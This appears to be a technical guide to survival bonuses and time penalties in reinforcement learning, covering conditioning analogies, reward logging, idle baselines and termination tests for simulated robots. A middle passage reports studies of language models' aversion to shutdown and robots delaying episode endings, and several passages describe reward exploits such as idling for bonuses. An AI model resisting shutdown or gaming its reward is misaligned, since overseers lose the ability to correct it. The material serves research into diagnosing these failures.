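A time penalty is more like escape, where an animal on an electrified floor gets relief only by doing whatever ends the shock. An agent in Mountain Car likewise stops losing points only by reaching the flag. The penalty also depends on how fast the agent works, so it is more like a ratio schedule than an interval one. If a task takes 100 useful actions and each step loses one point, an agent that performs a useful action on every step loses 100 points, while an agent that performs one on every second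 step loses 200. The argument that weak contingency leads to habit therefore hardly applies to a time penalty once the agent can complete the task.

Before then, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does, which resembles a shock the animal cannot escape. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss learned helplessness, in which rats given inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks even when they can. They note that researchers have also called artificial agents helpless after trapping them among punishing outcomes. The parallel is limited, because the robots trained by Vasan and colleagues started out in this position and still learned their tasks.

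### Devaluation and contingency tests on artificial agents

As *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, researchers often model goal-directed control in animals as model-based learning, in which an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, and habitual control as model-free learning, in which it stores only how much reward each action has brought. PPO, SAC and TD3, which trained most of the robots described so far, are model-free.

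The simplest devaluation test is almost pointless on a robot trained with a survival bonus. After training, the policy is a fixed function from observations to actions, and the reward is not one of its inputs. If the designer reduces the bonus to zero and doesn't resume training, the robot will behave exactly as before. The same would happen to a robot trained on a reward that works like a ratio schedule. Both robots are habitual by the psychologists' definition, but because of the algorithm rather than the schedule.

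The tests are more informative for agents that can respond to the change. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment could recalculate what to do, and a language-model agent could read that the reward had changed. An agent with a memory of recent events might notice that an action had stopped having its usual effect. For a model-free robot, a designer could continue training after the change and measure how quickly the behaviour adjusts, but this would measure relearning rather than what the robot had already learned.

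The link between model-free learning and habit is also uncertain in people. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people's use of model-based learning predicted their sensitivity to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to it. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-game experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour.

No published experiment appears to have used either test on an agent trained with a survival bonus or a time penalty. The comparisons in the table above are therefore based on how the rewards work, not on measurements of such agents. Related research has similar gaps. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of these tests was conclusive.

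### Inflexible routines or sensitivity to endings

The animal research and the mathematics of the reward suggest two predictions about an agent trained on a survival bonus. One is that it will learn an inflexible routine, because the bonus is the same on every step and so gives little evidence that any particular action matters. In the rate-correlation model, every sample of time would contain the same number of rewards, leaving no variation to correlate with behaviour. Standing still was often the policy that earned the most, so the robots that learned it may have been repeating the best available action, even though they look like examples of an inflexible routine.

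Garr and colleagues' results count against this prediction. Their rats were more goal-directed when rewards were frequent, regardless of the correlation, and a survival bonus is as frequent as a reward can be. This evidence is only suggestive, because their rats still had to press a lever for food.

The other prediction is that rewarding an agent for continuing makes it sensitive to whatever ends the episode. If a fall ends the episode, a survival bonus affects the comparison between actions only through the risk of falling, so it teaches the agent which movements and situations lead to a fall.

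Much of the disagreement comes from measuring contingency over different periods. Suppose the probability of falling is 0.001 per step with a careful gait and 0.01 with a careless one. The chance of collecting the next bonus is then 99.9% with the careful gait and 99% with the careless one. But with a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted total is about 91 for the careful gait and 50 for the careless one. There is therefore almost no contingency over the next step, but a strong one over the next few hundred. Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximise reward over the longer period, which favours the second prediction.

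In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a Hopper robot dived forwards just before its time ran out. This is some direct evidence for this prediction, since the robot was less cautious when it had less to lose. But it had practised this ending many times in training, so the dive does not show that it would adjust to a new rule.

Sensitivity to endings also differs from goal-directed control. A robot that learned to react to a tilting torso because tilting led to falls may keep reacting the same way after falls stop ending the episode. Both predictions would then be partly right. A model-free agent will most likely adjust finely to the signs of an ending that it met in training, but adjust little when the rule for ending changes. An agent whose episodes all run to a time limit should learn neither kind of adjustment, since it cannot control when the rewards stop.

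### Avoiding an ending for its own sake

Training on a survival bonus gives an agent a reason to avoid termination, because continuing is itself rewarded. Almost any other positive reward that continues over time also gives it a reason, because the agent needs more time to achieve something else.

Hopper rewards both forward speed and staying upright. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second and would otherwise never fall. Ignoring the small control cost, it earns 2 points per step for speed and 1 for staying upright. At γ = 0.99, a fall loses it 200 points of future speed reward and 100 points of future survival bonus. If the designer removed the bonus, two thirds of the robot's incentive to stay up would remain. A robot that avoids falling has not necessarily learned to do so because of the bonus, and we can't tell which reward was responsible by watching it walk.

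An agent rewarded for continuing and an agent that needs time only for its task have different incentives when ending the episode would not harm the task. If the task is complete, or if finishing it ends the episode, only the first has a reason to delay. This is why the butter robot in the previous section waited beside the plate.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested a related distinction in language models, though not ones trained on survival bonuses. It examined whether models still responded to threats of shutdown or deletion in the final round of a game, when no future reward was at stake. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversion to deletion was slightly stronger in that round, which is hard to explain if the aversion came only from the prospect of earning more. The paper mentions safety training as a possible explanation for results of this kind.

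*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives more support to the idea of continuing as a means to an end. It gave language-model agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule could help them, and they rarely broke one. Whether they did depended more on whether the shortcut was useful or essential for the task than on added text about threats to the agent's existence.

Neither result shows what a reward for continuing would do. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about death, shutdown and machines that resist being switched off, so it may produce the response that such text makes likely. Schulz and Scheuber raise this problem for studies of anxiety in language models, and find that none of the 43 studies they examined ruled it out. A robot trained from scratch has no such text in its training, and its designer can train a second copy without the bonus, so it is better suited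 to testing whether a survival bonus changes how an agent treats an ending.

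## How to test what an agent trained on such rewards has learned

An agent's total reward doesn't show how much of it came from doing the task and how much from letting time pass. The seven checks below help separate the two. Four need only the trained agent and its records, and three need further training.

### Log every reward term

Recording each reward term separately, as a total per episode and an average per step, shows where a rise in score comes from. For example, a Humanoid's score might rise from 1,000 to 4,500 during training. If the survival bonus of 5 per step accounts for the whole rise, the robot has learned to stay up for 900 steps instead of 200. The average forward reward per step shows whether it has also learned to walk.

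Gymnasium returns the separate reward terms on every step, but logs from before version 5 may contain errors. According to the Farama Foundation, the field for the control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead, or left out the term's weight.

Reward logs can't show behaviour that no reward term measures. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose reward no longer included a penalty for turning its waist. The robot kept its waist twisted to the 45° limit on every step, yet it had a higher average reward than a corrected policy (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% of the time compared with 5.3%). Logs should therefore include physical quantities such as joint angles, speed and distance.

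Videos help too, because different failures can produce the same reward statistics, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their comparisons, a language model revised rewards using only such statistics, and the humanoid learned to throw a package it should have pushed. But people judge some things poorly from video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, human ratings correlated at 0.78 with measured success on robot-arm tasks but only at 0.57 on Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, where speed often matters.

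### Compute the idle policy's score

An idle policy, run for full episodes and scored with the same reward, gives a baseline for the trained agent's score. The simplest idle policy outputs zero or one fixed pose on every step. If the robot can't balance under such a policy, researchers can instead train an agent on the bonus alone, much as Kostrikov and colleagues did with their constant discriminator. A time penalty needs two baselines: a policy that does nothing until the time limit and one that ends the episode as fast as it can.

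Researchers often report how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a threshold score. Mania and colleagues cite earlier thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for Humanoid, and argue that neither is a meaningful test of walking, because an agent can earn nearly 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. They used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

The table compares these and other thresholds from their paper with the bonus for a full episode. The last column gives the average speed a robot needs to earn the rest of each threshold, ignoring the penalties for control and contact.

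| Task | Threshold | Bonus over 1,000 steps | Remainder | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2,500 | 5,000 | None | 0 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5,280 | 5,000 | 280 | 0.2 m/s |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 m/s |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.1 m/s |
| Walker2D | 4,390 | 1,000 | 3,390 | 3.4 m/s |
| Ant | 3,580 | 1,000 | 2,580 | 2.6 m/s |

A Humanoid can pass the lowest threshold by standing for a little over 500 steps, or about 7.5 seconds. To pass 5,280, it has to move only 3.4 metres in 15 seconds. The other robots' thresholds are more demanding because the bonus is less than a third of each.

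A clearer score measures how far the agent has come from the idle policy to the best known one:

(score − idle score) ÷ (best score − idle score)

If the best Humanoid score is 11,500 and standing still scores about 5,000, a score of 6,000 is 52% of the best score but only 15% of the way from standing still to the best.

A robot that has learned to move can still score below the idle baseline. After a million training steps on Walker2D, Mania and colleagues' search averaged 894, less than the 1,000 a robot gets for standing still. A robot that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 220 steps would get a similar score, 880.

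Simple policies other than standing still are also worth testing as baselines. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks whose walking reward multiplies scores for posture, speed and gentle control. Nine of the 67 learned policies tested earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much.

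In some experiments on robot-arm tasks, researchers checked before training that each proposed reward gave an expert a higher total than a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. It would be especially weak for a survival bonus, because a random policy soon falls and stops collecting the bonus. Comparing the expert with an idle policy is a harder test.

### Evaluate without the time-based term

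One test is to score the trained agent again without the survival bonus or time penalty, leaving the training reward unchanged. For a robot that should travel, distance and speed are easier to interpret than points of reward. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores Hopper by forward displacement, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best method averages 1.

A total of 3,120 on Hopper shows why the parts matter. These two invented robots have the same total:

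| Measurement | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3,120 | 3,120 |
| Survival bonus | 1,000 | 700 |
| Forward reward | 2,121 | 2,421 |
| Control cost | −1 | −1 |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 700 steps |
| Distance | 17.0 m | 19.4 m |
| Average speed | 2.1 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Ending | Time limit | Fall |

The first robot is steadier, and the second is faster and travels further before it falls. Which is better depends on what the designer wants. A report could give the first robot's reward as "3,120 in total: 1,000 for survival and 2,120 for movement, with no falls".

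If staying up is the whole task, as in Cart Pole, removing the bonus leaves no reward to score the agent by. The right measure is then how long the agent keeps the pole balanced.

Exploration noise can make an agent seem to have learned something it hasn't, so this check is best run without it. Bora trained a humanoid to lift one foot, and during training the foot appeared to reach 61–69% of its target height. Without the noise, the robot didn't lift it at all. Random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass. Bora's corrected measure counts height only when the foot presses on the ground with a force of less than 1 newton.

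### Comparing scores before and after Gymnasium version 5

Scores on version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks may not be comparable with scores on earlier versions, partly because version 5 stopped giving the healthy reward on steps when the robot was unhealthy. Version 5 came with Gymnasium 1.0, which Towers, Terry and Kwiatkowski announced in *Gymnasium v1.0* (2024).

The Farama Foundation lists the correction for Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid, and for two pole-balancing tasks, *Inverted Pendulum* and *Inverted Double Pendulum*.

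| Task | Extra reward per fall in old versions | Other changes in version 5 that can affect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | No change to the robot or the other reward terms |
| Walker2D | 1 | Friction of the right foot raised from 0.9 to 1.9, to match the left |
| Humanoid | 5 | Contact cost restored, after a bug kept it at 0 in version 4 |

By default, an episode terminates as soon as the robot is unhealthy, so the old versions gave the bonus for only one extra step per fall. A robot that lasts the full episode gets the same bonus in the old and new versions. The direct effect on a score of several thousand is therefore negligible.

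The effect on training may be larger, since the Farama Foundation reports faster learning. One likely reason is that value estimates start near zero, so before version 5 the bonus added about 5 to an untrained Humanoid's learning target whether or not it fell on that step. In version 5, the bonus adds 0 on a fall and 5 otherwise, so the algorithm gets immediate evidence that falling is bad.

The best way to compare is to retrain the older algorithm on version 5. Subtracting a point or two from its old scores would not make them comparable, because the training and the other changes affect the scores more. The Farama Foundation also warns that version 0.21 of Gym, the library's predecessor, slightly changed the Humanoid robot model, so Humanoid results from before and after that change can't be compared.

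### Retrain at several bonus sizes and discount factors

The procedure for setting a bonus compares agents trained with no bonus, the chosen bonus and a larger one. The same comparison also shows whether the bonus causes a behaviour.

Changing the discount factor provides a second test. Since the fall penalty is c/(1 − γ), these three settings all make it 100:

- a bonus of 0.5 at γ = 0.995
- a bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99
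- a bonus of 2 at γ = 0.98

If the fall penalty explains why a robot stands still, all three settings should produce similar behaviour. If a robot stands still in only one setting, the cause is more likely to be something else that γ affects, such as noise in the value estimates.

Each setting needs several training runs. Mania and colleagues' search succeeded on Walker2D in only 20% of runs. At that rate, three runs would all fail 51% of the time, and ten would all fail 11% of the time. It's also better to report how many robots stand still than to give only an average score. If five Humanoids stand still for 5,000 points and five run for 11,500, the average is 8,250, though no robot scored close to that.

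A fair comparison requires testing all the agents on the same tasks, especially if training makes tasks harder as the agent improves. When Bora resumed training from a saved policy, the software had not saved the difficulty settings, so the top commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and the average terrain level from 5.6 to 3.5. An agent retrained with a new bonus could seem better just because its tasks had become easier.

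### Examine how long episodes last and why they end

An evaluation should record each episode's length, whether it ended in termination or truncation, and which rule caused any termination. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an average length of 500 could mean that most robots fall about halfway through, or that half fall immediately and half never fall.

To estimate the fall probability h, the designer can divide the number of falls by the total number of steps. For example, 40 falls in 77,000 steps give h ≈ 0.0005. If the falls are spread through the episodes, the designer can use this estimate in the earlier condition for when moving is better than standing still. If they all happen in the first 50 steps of an episode, the robot has trouble getting started, and a single fall probability is misleading.

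A robot that never falls may still not have done its task. Bora's foot-lifting robot kept both feet on the ground, which made a fall unlikely. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, but the average joint error was well below the limit because it covered ten joints and the whole movement.

Pushing a robot at random moments can show whether it avoids falls in new situations. Bora first started many simulated robots together and pushed them all at the same time. With pushes from one side, 88% fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% after one of 2 metres per second. Because the robots were all at the same point in their stride, the test measured only the effect of a push at that point. With random timing and pushes from four directions, 3% of walking robots fell after the weaker push and 47% after the stronger one.

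### Change the termination rule

Gymnasium's robots have a setting, `terminate_when_unhealthy`, that controls whether a fall ends the episode. Turning this setting off after training shows what a robot does once it has fallen. But the robot has never practised on the floor, because falls ended its training episodes, so if it lies still, that is little evidence of what the bonus taught it.

Training new agents under the changed rule is more informative. To remove the incentive, the designer has to turn off termination and either set the bonus to zero or give it on every step, including those the agent spends on the floor. If termination is off but the bonus is still given only on healthy steps, it becomes an occupancy reward. With both changes, the bonus no longer favours any policy, so if the new agents also stand still, the bonus is not the cause.

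A finish line can show whether an agent delays a harmless ending. Suppose a robot that can stand safely moves along a track, and crossing the line ends the episode with a reward of 50. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a survival bonus of 1 per step makes waiting indefinitely before the line worth 100. A robot trained with the bonus should therefore stop before the line, while one trained without it should cross. If the reward for crossing is 150, both should cross.

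Both robots must train with the finish line in place and be able to observe their position. Hopper's observations leave out its position along the track by default, but setting `exclude_current_positions_from_observation=False` includes it.

### Change what the task rewards

The devaluation tests used on animals don't work on a fixed policy that can't observe its reward, but many robots observe a command, such as a target velocity, that the designer can change during a test. A robot that stands still at every commanded speed is ignoring the task, which is a different problem from continuing to move when commanded to stop.

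Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever the commanded speed was zero. The reward for matching the command was:

reward = e^(−(speed error)²/0.25)

This still gives 85% of the maximum reward at a drift of 0.2 metres per second, so even a slight benefit from stepping forward can outweigh the loss. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed for when the command was zero, which reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. An agent can therefore fail a command test because its reward was badly designed or because it hasn't learned from a good one.

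If the robot doesn't take commands, a tester can change the reward and continue training. For example, setting Hopper's `forward_reward_weight` to −1 rewards it for moving backwards. The tester then counts the training steps until the robot reliably moves backwards, and does the same for a copy trained without the survival bonus and a new robot trained from scratch. If the robot trained with the bonus takes longest, the bonus may have made its behaviour harder to change. All three need the same bonus during this final stage, because the bonus can also slow relearning by making the robot lose future reward when it falls.

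### Finding out why an agent idles

An agent may idle because idling is optimal under the reward, because training is stuck at a local optimum, or because the agent never found the task while exploring. In the second case, the agent has tried the task, but small changes to its policy towards doing the task well lower the return.

An experimenter should check that the task is possible before comparing these causes. Bora's humanoid had to copy a movement in which it lifted one foot while its centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the foot it stood on, so it could not balance. Seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration all failed. After Bora corrected the movement, simply playing it back kept the foot off the ground throughout.

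The tests below compare the agent with a competent policy, which could be a script, a policy trained without the bonus or one that copies demonstrations.

| Possible causes | Test | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Idling is optimal, or the optimiser is stuck | Continue training from the competent policy | If idling is optimal, the agent tends to return to it. If the optimiser was stuck, the agent keeps doing the task. |
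| Idling is optimal, or exploration never found the task | Compare the discounted returns of the competent and idle policies | If idling is optimal, the competent policy earns less. If exploration failed, it earns more. |
| The optimiser is stuck, or exploration never found the task | Search the training records for task reward | A stuck agent earned some and then stopped. An agent that never found the task earned almost none. |

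The comparison of returns has to use the same γ as training. Take a Humanoid with a bonus of 5 that walks at 1 metre per second and earns 6.25 per step, ignoring other costs:

| Discount factor γ | Fall probability when walking | Value of walking | Value of standing safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 569 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 314 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3,127 | 5,000 |

At γ = 0.99, only the skilled walker gets a higher discounted return than a standing robot, so a robot that walks clumsily can get stuck standing. At γ = 0.999, standing gets a higher return than even the skilled walk, so better optimisation would not get this robot to walk that way. Measuring returns at γ = 0.999 also requires longer episodes, because 37% of the value of standing comes after step 1,000.

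A test should compare the policies both with and without exploration noise. A walker that is safe without noise may fall often with it, and algorithms such as PPO maximise the return of the noisy policy. Idling can therefore be optimal during training even if walking would be better once the noise is off.

The last two causes can overlap. For Mania and colleagues' standing Humanoids, the survival bonus both created a local optimum and discouraged the exploration that could have led them out of it.

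The remedy depends on the cause. If idling is optimal, the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor γ. If the agent never found the task while exploring, more varied starting positions or an easier version of the task may be enough. If the optimiser is stuck, the designer can train without the bonus until the robot walks well, then restore it and check that the robot keeps walking.
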